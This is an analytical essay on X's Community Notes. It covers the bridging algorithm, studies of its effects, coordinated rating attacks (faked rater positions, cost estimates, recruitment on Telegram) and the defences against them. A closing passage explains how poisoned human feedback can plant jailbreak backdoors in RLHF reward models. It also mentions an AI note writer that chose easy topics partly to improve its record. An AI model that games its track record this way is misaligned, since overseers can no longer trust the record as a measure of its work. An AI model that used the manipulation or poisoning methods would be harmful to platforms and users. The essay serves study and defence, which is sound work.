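Community Notes doesn't pay its raters, so it can't outbid anyone who offers them money to lie. It relies instead on bridging, which requires a note to have support from raters who usually disagree with each other. This stops one side from publishing a note just by having more raters.

### From proposed note to public display

To join Community Notes on X, a person needs an account that has been active for at least six months, a verified phone number and a clean record under X's rules, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025). Meta's *Community Notes* lists similar conditions, except that contributors must be over 18 and can use two-factor authentication instead of a phone number.

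New contributors can rate notes but not write them. They rate each note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. A contributor's *rating impact* goes up when their rating matches the note's eventual status and down when it conflicts with that status. Contributors whose rating impact reaches 5 can write notes on any post.

At first, only contributors can see a new note, but a mistake in it can still spread. Columbia Journalism Review describes how somebody took a screenshot of an inaccurate note about a protest video before contributors had fully rated the note.

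Most contributors rate notes they come across while using X normally, so a post's raters are disproportionately people who follow its author.

When Community Notes was still a pilot called Birdwatch, it recommended a note if at least 84% of the note's ratings were "helpful". A group that supplied that share of a note's ratings could therefore get it published. *Birdwatch* (2022), by Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, all of whom worked at Twitter, describes the bridging algorithm that replaced this rule.

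### The model behind the score

The algorithm tries to predict every rating from a few numbers:

predicted rating = global mean + rater leniency + note score + (rater position × note position)

The *global mean* reflects how often raters generally find notes helpful, and *leniency* reflects how generous or harsh a particular rater tends to be. The *rater position* represents the rater's viewpoint as a number, and the *note position* shows which viewpoints the note appeals to. The model predicts a higher rating when the two positions have the same sign and a lower one when their signs differ. The *note score* is the support that remains after the model accounts for these four terms, and only this score determines whether the note appears.

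The algorithm chooses the numbers that minimise the following total over all ratings:

(actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (global mean² + leniency² + note score²) + 0.03 × (rater position² + note position²)

The first term penalises wrong predictions, and the other two penalise large values, which shrinks every number towards zero. The penalty on note scores is five times as heavy as the penalty on positions, so the algorithm attributes support to shared viewpoints where it can and raises the note score only for support that shared viewpoints don't explain.

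In the 2022 version, a note that scores at least 0.40 is "helpful" and appears under the post. A note that scores −0.08 or lower is "not helpful", and any note in between "needs more ratings".

#### Fitting a line to one note

For a single note, the calculation amounts to fitting a line to a graph of its ratings. The horizontal axis shows the raters' positions, and the vertical axis shows their ratings minus the global mean and each rater's leniency. The slope of the line is the note position. The note score is the line's height at position zero, midway between the two sides.

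Suppose a note's raters are at +0.5 and −0.5, and the global mean plus each rater's leniency is 0.2. If only the raters at +0.5 find the note helpful, the line rises from −0.2 to 0.8, with a slope of 1 and a height of 0.3 at the midpoint. If both sides find the note helpful, the line is flat at 0.8.

The table shows the results with and without the penalties, holding the raters' positions fixed.

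| Ratings | Score without penalties | Score with penalties | Slope with penalties | Displayed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides find it helpful | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0 | Yes |
| Only the +0.5 side finds it helpful, and the sides are equal in number | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.89 | No |
| The same, but 90% of the raters are at +0.5 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.90 | No |
| Everyone at +0.5 finds it helpful, and nobody at −0.5 rates it | Undetermined | 0.33 | 0.83 | No |

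The old 84% rule would have published the notes in the last two rows. In the last row, many different lines fit the ratings perfectly, so the ratings alone can't show whether the note is good or just partisan. The penalties determine which line is used, and that line attributes more of the support to the note's slope than to its score. More ratings from the same side, however many, would not raise the score to 0.40.

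#### Where the positions come from

The algorithm estimates raters' positions from their past ratings, at the same time as the model's other parameters. Raters don't report their politics. If two people keep giving opposite ratings to the same notes, the best fit puts them on opposite sides of zero. The resulting axis is the line along which raters disagree most regularly, and it may resemble left and right.

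These estimates are rough when data are scarce. During the pilot, half of all notes had four ratings or fewer, and half of all raters had rated eight notes or fewer. Wojcik and colleagues therefore left out notes with fewer than five ratings and raters with fewer than ten. They also gave each rater only one position, because a second barely improved the predictions.

Because the algorithm places raters along a single axis, it can miss disagreements that don't follow that axis. Suppose a note offends members of a small religious group who are evenly spread along the axis. Their objections lower the note's average rating, but the algorithm doesn't count them as a separate viewpoint whose support the note needs.

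### Support from both sides is neither truth nor majority opinion

Majority support doesn't guarantee a high note score. Nine in ten raters found the note in the third row of the table helpful, but it scored only 0.30.

A high score doesn't mean that the note is true, either, because bridging can correct for a bias that divides raters into opposing sides but not for a mistake that both sides make. Suppose a note wrongly states that a town's hospital has closed, and 95% of raters on each side find it helpful. With the same assumptions as before, its score is 0.65, so it appears. The local residents who know better are on both sides, and their ratings barely affect the score.

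Requiring agreement across viewpoints can still be useful indirectly, because when a note misrepresents the facts to help one side, the other side has a reason to notice. This works best when raters on both sides know something about the subject and are willing to approve an accurate note that embarrasses their own side.

### Do displayed notes reduce sharing?

In a December 2021 survey by Wojcik and colleagues, Twitter users who saw notes selected by the bridging algorithm were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than users who saw no note. The reduction was 22% for notes that passed the 84% rule. The share of users who found notes helpful was also higher for bridging notes than for notes from simpler methods, by about 3 percentage points among Democrats and 10 among Republicans.

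The 41% figure may be too high because the team used this survey to choose among algorithms, and the algorithm that scores best in such a comparison often does so partly by chance. In a second survey in April 2022, the reduction was 26%, though that survey included notes whose scores were too low for public display. Neither survey tested whether the notes were true, and a persuasive but false note could also make people less likely to agree with a post.

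Twitter then ran an experiment on the platform itself, showing notes to some randomly chosen users and not to others. Those who saw notes were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet the posts.

An experiment of this kind can't show how much less a post spreads overall, because if one person decides not to repost it, that person's followers may never see it, whichever group they are in. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) therefore compared whole posts in *Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online*. They tracked 40,074 posts from 2023 that had a proposed note, 6,753 of which ended up with a note displayed. They compared each of these 6,753 posts with an average of posts that had spread in the same way until its note appeared but never had a note displayed.

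| | Reduction after the note appeared | Reduction over the post's lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | 45.7% | 11.4% |
| Likes | 43.5% | 13.0% |
| Replies | 22.9% | 7.3% |
| Views | 14.0% | 5.7% |

The effect on reposts is much smaller over a post's lifetime because notes arrive late. The two percentages imply that only about a quarter of the reposts would have come after the note appeared. Mohammadi and colleagues cite similar findings by Renault and colleagues, who estimated that notes nearly halved reposts but took 15 hours on average to appear. By then, a post had usually reached 80% of its audience.

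Slaughter and colleagues didn't assign notes at random, so posts with displayed notes may have differed from the comparison posts in ways that past engagement didn't show. As a check, they repeated the analysis as if each note had appeared an hour earlier, and found no effect during that hour. This makes it less likely that engagement with the posts was already slowing for some other reason.

### Judging raters by the outcome

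After a first round of scoring, the algorithm discards the ratings of contributors if fewer than 66% of their eligible ratings matched the notes' provisional status. It then calculates the scores again. During the pilot, this test and similar ones for note writers removed roughly half of all raters and ratings.

To stop raters from earning a good helpfulness score by copying a note's known result, the system counts only ratings made beforehand, though raters can still guess the result. Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores* says that a rating counts only if it is made within 48 hours of the note's creation, because X publishes all ratings after that, and normally before the note first receives a status.

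Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, call this approach consensus-based auditing. They studied a September 2022 policy that tied the right to write notes to a contributor's rating impact. Writers can also lose this right if three of their last five notes are "not helpful".

Suppose each match adds one point to a new contributor's rating impact and each conflict subtracts one. Someone whose honest ratings match the outcome 55% of the time gains an average of 0.1 points per rating and needs about 50 ratings to reach 5. Someone who instead rates by guessing the outcome, and is right 80% of the time, needs about eight. Notes that stay at "needs more ratings" don't affect the total, so contributors also have a reason to avoid controversial notes that are likely to keep that status.

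Alimohammadi and colleagues model a strategic rating as a mixture:

reported rating = ρ × honest judgment + (1 − ρ) × expected outcome

If a contributor thinks a note deserves 0.9, expects the platform to settle on 0.2, and gives their own judgment a weight of 0.6, they report a rating of 0.62. The researchers prove that when contributors rate this way, some note scores stay wrong even as the numbers of raters and notes grow without limit. The researchers assume that people conform more on controversial notes, so their model can't be evidence that people do.

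#### What changed after September 2022

The researchers used X's public data and code to estimate raters' positions before and after 1 October 2022. They called the larger side the majority and the smaller side the minority.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Raters on the minority side | 41.6% | 36.2% |
| Average distance of those raters from the centre | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Correlation between alignment and rating | 0.792 | 0.525 |
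| Controversial posts that received a helpful note | 6.1% | 12.6% |
| Other posts that received a helpful note | 6.2% | 19.9% |
| Squared error in predicting the next week's ratings | 0.093 | 0.163 |

*Alignment* is the rater's position multiplied by the note's position. The correlation was calculated from 1,202 raters who were active in both periods, so newcomers' own ratings can't explain why it fell. The share of ratings that minority-side raters gave to controversial notes also fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters.

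#### How much the new policy explains

All of this is consistent with minority raters hiding their disagreement, but much else changed that autumn. Twitter began showing helpful notes to all its American users in October, and Elon Musk completed his purchase of the company later that month. Alimohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that the platform relaxed its definition of "helpful" at about the same time. The looser definition could help explain why more notes were classed as helpful, and why the increase was larger on topics where raters already agreed.

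Following the same 1,202 people doesn't solve the problem, because the notes they rated changed. If more notes concerned scams or doctored pictures, viewpoint would predict ratings less well even if every rater remained honest. The estimated positions may also have become less accurate, which would lower the correlation. The sharp rise in prediction error makes this a serious possibility.

The researchers also found that established raters moved further towards the majority than newcomers did. But both measurements were taken after 1 October, when the policy already applied to everyone, so the comparison can't show how either group would have behaved without the policy.

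Auditing by agreement began before September 2022. The algorithm that Wojcik and colleagues describe already had the 66% filter, and Community Notes applies different rules to notes from before and after 18 May 2022, which suggests that the filter was in use by then. The September policy made the incentive more visible and gave contributors more to lose.

Contributors have an incentive to conform, and the data are consistent with its having an effect, but a before-and-after comparison can't show how much of the change it caused. X could measure this by hiding rating impact from a random group of contributors and letting them write notes regardless of their record.

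#### Weighting raters by their consistency

Alimohammadi and colleagues propose to judge raters by how predictable they are instead of how often they agree with the outcome. Their method has three steps:

1. Fit the usual model.
2. Measure how far each rater's ratings typically are from the model's predictions for that rater. These gaps are called *residuals*.
3. Fit the model again, weighting each rater by 1 divided by the average squared residual.

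If one rater's residuals are typically 0.1 and another's are 0.3, the first gets nine times as much weight. A rater who regularly disagrees with the majority keeps full influence as long as the disagreement follows a stable pattern.

On ratings from July 2023 to June 2024, this method reduced the average error in predicting the next week's ratings by 5.7% and the median error by 28%. But a method that predicts ratings better may not be better at identifying accurate notes. A partisan who always supports one side is highly predictable, and might get more weight than a careful person who judges each note on the evidence. The researchers also assume that everyone rates honestly when they prove that the method is statistically efficient, and they leave open whether it would make people more honest.

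Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) object that the current Community Notes model gives all raters equal influence once it has accounted for ideology. In *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, they propose an alternative that takes quality into account.

### When disagreement works as a veto

In the worked example, suppose the two sides have equally many raters and one side unanimously finds a note helpful. The note then needs support from about 32% of the other side to reach a score of 0.40. If more than about 68% of that side reject it, it doesn't appear, even if those raters never coordinate.

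Wojcik and colleagues warned in 2022 that the algorithm needs at least a few people on each side who can agree, and that in an extreme case it might identify good notes only on trivial topics. They accepted some of this risk because they considered publishing a bad note worse than missing a good one.

#### The Los Angeles ballot rumour

After the Los Angeles mayoral primary on 2 June 2026, posts on X claimed that the conservative candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of the 24,000 votes in a late update. The Associated Press's automated feed had added some candidates' votes a minute before it added his. Across the two updates, Pratt received 21,870 votes, more than either of his main rivals.

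In *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, DiResta (2026) found 60 proposed notes on 29 posts that repeated the rumour. Those posts had about 25 million views in total. Of the notes, 51 debunked the rumour, many citing official results, and eight defended it. By 10 June, X had displayed none of the 60.

Only 10.9% of proposed notes are visible, according to Social Media Lab's *About the NoteTracker Dashboard*, so a few failures would be unremarkable. If each of the 60 notes had an independent 10.9% chance of appearing, the probability that none would appear would be about 0.1%. But the notes weren't independent, since people who rejected one correction probably rejected the others for the same reason.

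The dashboard distinguishes notes with too few ratings from deadlocked ones, and it classified nearly all of these notes as deadlocked. DiResta attributes this to partisan raters who refused to accept the correction. That is the most plausible explanation, although she examined the notes and their status, not the individual ratings that would show who rejected them. She reports no evidence of collusion, and the arithmetic above shows that the deadlock could occur without it.

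The county's records could settle this question, and the federal prosecutor in Los Angeles had reviewed them and called the claim false. The algorithm can use such evidence only through the raters.

#### Wider counts

In October 2026, the company NewsGuard examined posts on X that made false claims about the coming US midterm elections. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* reports that only 13 had a note and 93.1% did not. These figures imply about 189 posts in total.

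NewsGuard's count doesn't explain why corrections appeared so rarely. For some posts, contributors may have written no note, or too few people may have rated it. In a more informative earlier count, reported by Fortune (2024), the Center for Countering Digital Hate found 283 misleading posts about that year's US elections, and found that 209 of them (74%) had accurate notes that weren't displayed. The two organisations chose their posts separately, so the difference between 74% and 93.1% doesn't show that the system got worse.

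Simulations in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* also showed that the algorithm suppresses a substantial share of helpful notes. Ordinary partisan disagreement can block notes, and people also sometimes organise to block them, as the next section explains.

### AI systems now write many of the notes

X has let people submit AI-written notes since July 2025, although human contributors still rate them. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all visible notes, according to the news outlet Indicator. Keith Coleman, the X executive in charge of product, told the outlet that people valued AI-written notes, citing their growing number as evidence.

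This gives a few operators a great deal of influence over which posts get corrections, in which languages and from which sources, although the bridging requirement still means a note needs support from both sides, whoever wrote it. One flaw in a program can also affect many notes. During the Los Angeles rumour, X's own AI tool confirmed that the screenshot of the vote count was real and drafted a note that supported the false claim. Raters didn't approve that note either.

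AI writers also have an incentive to choose easy subjects, because X restricts writers whose notes are too rarely rated helpful. In the newsletter Agents of Influence, DiResta describes an AI note writer that she built to correct election rumours. It also began writing about health, partly to improve its record. Its notes on harmless subjects, such as the causes of body odour, were rated helpful, but raters reacted very negatively to notes saying COVID vaccines are safe.

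## Coordinated rating of Community Notes and the defences against it

Many accurate Community Notes already fail to appear because honest raters disagree about them, so colluders who want to suppress a note only have to add to that disagreement. Promoting a bad note is harder because they have to imitate agreement between people who usually disagree.

### Suppression in a simulated system

Researchers can't easily measure suppression on X itself, because they don't know which notes deserve to appear or which raters are honest. The preprint *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* uses simulated data in which both are known. The simulation had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.84 million ratings, spread very unevenly across notes and raters, as on X. The researchers assigned every note a true helpfulness and a true position, generated ratings from those values,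 and ran X's public scoring code on the ratings. They could then count how many deserving notes the algorithm failed to publish.

The algorithm made many mistakes even when every rater was honest, mostly because it had too few ratings. When 2,000 raters each rated all of 2,000 notes, it missed only 1.3% of the deserving notes. When raters judged as few notes as real contributors do, it missed 30–40%, and a similar share of the notes it published didn't deserve to appear.

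The researchers then made some raters dishonest. In one version, these raters rejected any note they thought was helpful, whichever side it favoured, and rated everything else honestly. They had no common target and acted independently. Once they made up about 12% of raters, the algorithm published only undeserving notes. When they rejected helpful notes only about 70% of the time, they had to make up more than 20% of raters to produce the same result.

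In the other version, dishonest raters rejected only the helpful notes that leaned one way, as a party's supporters might to protect their politicians from correction. When these raters reached about 5%, the algorithm began to miss more of the targeted notes than of the others. At about 20%, it missed every deserving note in the targeted group. The share of targeted notes it published fell from around 20% to around 1%, while notes on the other side appeared about as often as before.

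The scoring formula from the previous section roughly explains why 20% is enough. That section's examples set the global mean plus a rater's leniency at 0.2, but Selvam and colleagues, in the study of promotion described below, use 0.34 for a typical rater on X. A "helpful" rating counts as 1, which is 0.66 above that level. If every rater on both sides finds a note helpful, the penalty on large values reduces the score to 0.66/1.15, or 0.57. If 20% of the raters reject the note, the score is 0.46/1.15, which is exactly the cut-off of 0.40. This calculation holds everything else fixed, whereas in the simulation the dishonest ratings also changed the algorithm's estimates of raters and other notes.

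The researchers varied how polarised the honest raters were and whether they preferred to rate notes from their own side or the other side. Depending on the combination, dishonest raters had to make up between 5% and 19% of raters to suppress 90% of the deserving targeted notes. The system was most robust when honest raters weren't polarised and rated notes from both sides equally often. A likely reason is that a note with lopsided support starts with a lower score, so fewer dishonest ratings can push it below 0.40.

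#### Twenty per cent of what?

These percentages are shares of all raters in the system, and the simulation gave dishonest raters a random selection of notes to rate. X's data from June 2025 contained about 1.15 million raters, so 20% would be about 230,000 accounts, and few groups could recruit that many.

But contributors on X can choose which notes they rate. The average note in the simulation had 92 ratings. If 92 honest people have rated a note, 23 colluders who all rate it too supply 20% of its ratings. The simulation therefore probably overstates how many people it takes to suppress one particular note, though it may be realistic about how many it takes to suppress everything one side writes.

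### Why the rater filter fails

The algorithm discards a contributor's ratings if too few of them match the notes' provisional status. In the simulation, this filter caught almost all the dishonest raters while they were rare, but it stopped working at about the point where deserving notes disappeared.

Suppose a dishonest rater has judged 40 notes, 20 of which are helpful notes that the group wants to suppress. If those 20 notes have the provisional status "helpful", only half of the rater's ratings match the notes' statuses, and the filter removes the rater. But if the group is large enough to keep the 20 notes at "needs more ratings", the filter ignores all ratings of those notes. It then judges the rater only on the other 20 ratings, which were honest and mostly match, so the rater appears highly reliable.

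The researchers attribute the collapse to the filter's failure, but a test in their supplement suggests that the filter gave little protection in the first place. When they turned it off, the results barely changed. When the dishonest raters shared a target, most of the people the filter removed were honest.

They suggest looking instead for raters who undervalue notes that the algorithm has published. A sudden fall in the number of published notes from one side could also be a warning sign. But a platform would need to know which notes belong to that side, and the algorithm's estimates of note positions became less accurate during an attack.

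The paper describes only two parts of X's system, the scoring model and this filter. X runs several other safeguards, so the percentages are better read as a test of the core algorithm than as the number of colluders needed to defeat the full system today.

### Faking support from both sides

Selvam and colleagues studied the opposite aim, getting a poor note published. Four of the seven authors work on Community Notes at xAI, and the lead author was an intern on the team. They know the system from the inside but have an interest in showing that its defences work.

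The algorithm infers raters' positions only from their past ratings, and the attack exploits this. One group can build up accounts that seem to belong to opposing camps, then have all of them support the same note. The algorithm counts this as agreement between people who usually disagree.

To test whether this is feasible, the researchers added 100 simulated accounts to X's real data and had each one rate 100 existing notes. They aimed to spread the accounts' positions evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, and obtained a range of −0.4 to 0.4. X publishes ratings only after 48 hours, so an attacker has to predict how the algorithm will score newer notes. The researchers trained a small model on the text of past notes, and its predictions were accurate enough.

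An example shows how much a faked position is worth. Suppose 20 raters at +0.5 find a note helpful and five at −0.5 don't. With the same value of 0.34 as before, nine extra supporters have the following effect:

| Ratings on the note | Score |
|---|---|
| 20 supporters on one side and five opponents on the other | 0.17 |
| The same, plus nine supporters at +0.5 | 0.18 |
| The same, plus nine supporters with faked positions at −0.4 | 0.41 |

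Bridging works as intended against the nine open partisans, whose support hardly matters. The nine disguised ones get the note published.

#### How many notes are this easy to promote

Selvam and colleagues calculated how many extra ratings each note would need to reach 0.40. They used notes less than two weeks old because X locks the status of older ones. The table shows the share of notes that needed fewer than ten extra ratings.

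| Score before the attack | Faked positions between −0.4 and 0.4 | Faked positions between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Below −0.05 ("not helpful") | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Below 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Below 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| Below 0.40 (all notes under the cut-off) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The 10.7% figure in the paper's summary is correct only if fake accounts can take any position that real raters have. The simulated accounts got no further than 0.4 from the centre, so the 7.0% figure has better support.

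Notes just below the cut-off are much more vulnerable. If about nine notes in ten score below 0.40, the table implies that roughly half of those between 0.24 and 0.40 could pass with fewer than ten extra ratings. Some of these notes should pass, because an accurate note can get a middling score when one side objects to it. The measure shows how easily colluders could change a note's status, not how many false notes they could publish.

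The count also assumes that nobody else rates the note. A note that appears under a popular post attracts more raters, who may vote it down again, so colluders might have to keep adding ratings. But the researchers added ratings one at a time and didn't search for the best combination, so a careful attacker might need fewer ratings.

#### When a rejection raises the score

The researchers also found that a "not helpful" rating can increase a note's score. Suppose ten raters at −0.5 all find a note helpful and nobody else has rated it. The algorithm attributes much of their support to their shared viewpoint and scores the note at only 0.28.

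If the note appealed to that viewpoint, a rater at −1 should like it even more. When a rater at −1 instead rejects it, the shared viewpoint no longer explains the support. The line that the algorithm fits to the ratings becomes almost flat, and its height at the midpoint, which is the note's score, rises to 0.50. If the same rater had found the note helpful, the score would have risen only to 0.32.

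This happens only when existing raters are tightly clustered on one side and the new rater is further out in the same direction. Selvam and colleagues expect it to be an attacker's best option only in rare cases, but they still consider it an undesirable property. It also shows how unreliable the score is when only one side has rated a note.

### What an attack costs

Selvam and colleagues estimate the cost of promoting one note as

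cost = prediction model + (ratings needed × accounts per rating × cost of an account) + (ratings needed × cost of a rating)

The prediction model costs almost nothing, because X's data and code are public and converting all the notes into a form the model can use costs less than $20. Each account needs a phone number, which costs about $3 a month. Each rating takes about ten seconds of work, worth 5 cents at California's minimum wage. Ten ratings from ten accounts therefore cost $30 + $0.50 = $30.50.

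The estimate leaves out the work of building up the accounts' positions. If each of the ten accounts first has to rate 100 notes by hand, that adds $50. Accounts must also be six months old before they can join, and paying for ten phone numbers for that long would cost $180 instead of $30. Even so, a political campaign or a company could easily afford the total, and could use the same accounts to promote other notes.

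X could try to make each part of an attack harder, but most ways of doing so would also make the system worse for honest people. Withholding the data would make it harder to train the prediction model, but outsiders could no longer check the algorithm. Stricter identity checks would shut out some legitimate contributors, and tests that block bots would annoy people and slow down rating. Raising the cut-off would reduce the number of notes that appear and delay those that do.

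Another option is to give each rater more than one position, so that a note has to bridge several kinds of disagreement. Selvam and colleagues worry that the algorithm would then look for agreement between people who differ in unimportant ways, such as whether they like humorous notes.

That leaves the number of accounts per rating, which is currently one, because any contributor can rate any note.

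### Asking a random sample of raters

X can make coordinated rating require more accounts by choosing raters at random, as Facebook did for its survey. If X asked a random 1% of contributors to rate each note, a group that needs ten ratings would need 1,000 accounts to have ten chosen on average, and fewer than ten would be chosen about 46% of the time. The 1,000 accounts would cost $3,000 a month, compared with $30 for ten.

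X lets everyone rate notes because counting only the ratings it solicits would waste most of contributors' work. It already solicits ratings through notifications and a tab that Community Notes' *Needs Your Help ranking* describes as a way to get people with diverse perspectives to rate each note. The new safeguard calculates a second score from only the solicited ratings. If this score differs too much from the one based on all ratings, the note doesn't appear.

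Selvam and colleagues say this makes an attack harder without excluding anyone or slowing down rating. Their argument is mostly convincing, but the second score is less precise because it uses fewer ratings. If X tolerates only small differences between the two scores, it will block good notes by chance, but if it tolerates large ones, a moderate attack may get through.

The hundredfold increase in accounts also assumes that colluders can't influence which notes X asks them to rate. The 1% rate is an illustration. X has deployed the safeguard, but outsiders have little evidence of how well it works, and the paper doesn't report how large X's sample is or how often the safeguard has stopped an attack.

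### What the other safeguards stop

X also looks for accounts that rate the same notes suspiciously alike. It can discard their ratings, or recalculate the scores without them to see which notes' scores change the most. This is the most direct defence against the attack that Selvam and colleagues describe, because a group leaves a clearer pattern each time it reuses its accounts, though it is harder to detect if it uses each account for only one target. As with the group detection methods described earlier, honest raters who share interests may also look suspicious.

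Another check recalculates each note's score without the most active 0.1% of raters, or about 1,150 people if X has 1.15 million raters. If the new score is too low, the note needs more ratings before it can appear. This makes it difficult for a few accounts to promote many notes, because rating that often puts them in the excluded group. The check does little against a single attack by accounts that otherwise behave normally, and it can delay a good note supported mainly by very active volunteers.

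X also requires at least four "helpful" ratings, and sometimes more, from each side of the midpoint. This rule would block the note that gained from a rejection, since nobody on the other side had rated it. Accounts with faked positions satisfy the rule automatically, so that attack needs at most a few more accounts. The rule also delays honest notes, particularly those on subjects that only one side follows.

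Notes already tend to arrive late, so even a few extra hours let more people see misleading posts without a good note.

#### Less protection against suppression

Most of these defences can keep a note from appearing but can't restore one that colluders have voted down. This is true of the sample check, the exclusion of very active raters and the minimum support from each side, which also give a good note more tests to pass. Detecting accounts that rate alike is more useful against coordinated downvoting, because X can then discard dishonest rejections as well as dishonest support.

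A group can also suppress a note without faking anyone's position. Suppose a published note scores 0.57 with the support of 20 raters, ten at +0.5 and ten at −0.5. Six opponents split evenly between the two sides are enough to lower the score to 0.37, and it takes seven if they are all on one side. Bridging therefore adds only one to the number of votes partisans need to suppress the note, although it made nine open partisans almost useless for promoting one.

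Selvam and colleagues also ran their calculation in reverse and found that a handful of ratings could bring many published notes below 0.40. X protects such notes slightly by keeping them visible, in some cases, until their scores fall below 0.39. But another rule may help colluders. Raters can attach reasons to their ratings, and if many choose a criticism such as "sources not included or unreliable", the note needs a score of 0.50 instead of 0.40. Colluders can choose that criticism even when a note is well sourced.

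### Five accounts in a British election

Indicator found what it says may be the first documented case of people systematically manipulating Community Notes for political purposes. During the 2024 UK election, five accounts worked to remove notes from 84 posts by then prime minister Rishi Sunak and other accounts connected to the Conservative Party. They voted against 97% of the corrective notes on those posts. They also proposed their own notes saying that no correction was needed, sometimes in identical words.

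The identical wording and shared targets are good evidence that the accounts were coordinated. Two of the five were active almost only during the election, which suggests their owners cared more about the campaign than about Community Notes. But Indicator couldn't establish who ran the accounts. It could have been five people working together, or one person using Sybil accounts, with or without the party's knowledge.

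It is less clear how much the accounts achieved. Indicator reports that an unusually high share of the notes lost their visible status, which is consistent with the accounts having suppressed them. However, notes on politicians' posts probably attract more opposition than most during an election, and other Conservative supporters may have voted against the same notes. The accounts might also have concentrated on notes that were already likely to lose their status. Indicator also reports that some notes stayed visible and that the group's objections weren't always wrong, so the loss of a note didn't always reduce accuracy.

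Because X publishes its ratings and code, researchers could test this more directly by recalculating the scores without the five accounts. If a note regained its status, those accounts' ratings would have caused it to disappear, unless X's other safeguards would have removed it anyway. The test would miss any other raters the accounts had persuaded or recruited.

Indicator links its findings to the simulation in which 5–20% of raters could suppress targeted notes, but five accounts are a tiny fraction of X's raters. The calculation by Selvam and colleagues is a closer match because it shows that a few votes can remove a note whose score is near the cut-off.

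### Appeals on Telegram

Colluders can also recruit in public. CJR's *Get Noted* (2025), a report from Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, describes a Telegram channel called Shadow of Ezra, with more than 160,000 subscribers. An X account of the same name had posted that Jacqueline Kennedy used "vitamin B" as a code for methamphetamine in a recorded phone call. A note refuting the claim was rated "helpful" about three hours after it was proposed. The channel then asked its subscribers to rate the note "not helpful". About 24 hours later, the note was back at "needs more ratings" and no longer visible. The Tow Center found at least 20 other such appeals from this channel and one other.

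The messages prove that the channels tried to organise votes, which is hard to establish from ratings alone, but not that the appeal brought the note down. Notes can lose their status without any campaign, because a visible note attracts new raters who may dislike it. The Tow Center doesn't report how many subscribers were Community Notes contributors or how many voted, though a small number might have been enough. If one subscriber in 10,000 had responded, the note would have received 16 extra rejections, more than twice as many as it took to remove the note with 20 supporters in the earlier example.

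To find out, a researcher could check whether "not helpful" ratings surged after the message, and whether the same people also responded to the channel's other appeals. Even that wouldn't show that they all colluded, because some may have read the note and honestly disagreed with it.

Methods that look for repeated patterns have particular trouble with public appeals, because a channel this size could get different people to vote each time, and they would be real contributors with ordinary histories. Asking a random sample for ratings would protect a note better, provided X used the sample to restore notes as well as to block them.

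### Whether to export the system

Meta bases its version of Community Notes on X's public algorithm. It asked its Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews its content decisions, which countries to leave out when it expands the system beyond the United States. In *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, published in March 2026, the Board advised Meta to leave out countries with a history of large-scale, coordinated disinformation networks until data show that its safeguards work against such networks. The Board also recommended keeping the system out of countries in crisis or prolonged conflict, where armed groups or governments might use it to make propaganda look credible.

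The Board reasons that bridging needs enough independent people who rate in good faith, and that a country where someone already runs thousands of fake accounts may not have them. It cited the simulation's figure of 5–20% as a reason to doubt existing safeguards. The figure is less informative about Meta than about X, since Meta hasn't published comparable data and the simulation tested only part of X's system. But the Board's advice doesn't depend on the exact percentage, because the Board is asking Meta to show that its own defences work.

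The Board was also concerned that a note on Meta's platforms can still lose its status in the two weeks after it appears, which gives colluders time to keep voting against it. Locking the status sooner would prevent this but would also make false notes harder to remove.

Meta told the Board that it monitors contributors for signs of manipulation and had not detected any coordinated gaming. This is only weak evidence of safety, because the programme was at an early stage and limited to the United States, and an undetected campaign would have produced the same report.

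Meta also admits contributors gradually and at random from a waiting list. This prevents a group from signing up today to vote on a post tomorrow, but it doesn't reduce the group's share of contributors. If 10% of the people on the list are colluders, about 10% of the people Meta admits will be too.

Meta's *Community Notes PAO*, updated in June 2026, says the company is implementing the Board's recommendation "in part". Meta intends to tell the Board about its progress and the criteria it considers, which may include a framework for deciding when to omit a country. The Board had asked for Meta's criteria every six months during the initial expansion, with evidence of how Meta applied them to each country. Meta said it would discuss the format and content of its reports as the expansion develops. It acknowledged the advice to stay out of a market until it has reduced the risks there, but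 didn't name any country it would leave out.

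## How manipulated feedback reaches AI systems

A false rating on X can help publish or remove one note. False ratings used to train an AI model can change its answers to many questions that nobody rated.

The best-known method of training on ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A developer trains a reward model on people's choices between answers, then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model scores these new answers based on what it learned from the raters. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) points out that manipulators can't rate the new answers themselves. They have to teach the reward model something false and hope that it carries over to those answers.

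### From comparisons to scores

Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry formula:

probability that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If two answers have equal scores, each wins half the time. An answer that leads by one point has a 73% chance of winning, and one that leads by two points has an 88% chance.

The formula also works in reverse, turning choices into scores. A's score minus B's is A's *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of A's share of the choices divided by B's. If 70% of raters prefer A, the difference is ln(70/30), or 0.85. A reward model has to score answers to thousands of prompts at once, so the developer adjusts it until its scores make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

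These scores don't reflect how strong each preference is. A rater who finds A slightly better written counts as much as one who knows that B is dangerous.

Training the language model on these scores then exaggerates small majorities. Developers usually limit how far the model can move from its earlier behaviour, using a setting called β (beta). If training ran to its mathematical optimum, it would multiply the model's odds of giving A instead of B by

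e^(score gap/β)

With β at 0.1, a common choice, a 70% preference for A multiplies the model's odds of giving A rather than B by about 4,800. A model that started out giving both answers equally often would end up giving A almost every time, even though 30% of raters preferred B. Real training usually stops short of the optimum, but it moves the model in this direction.

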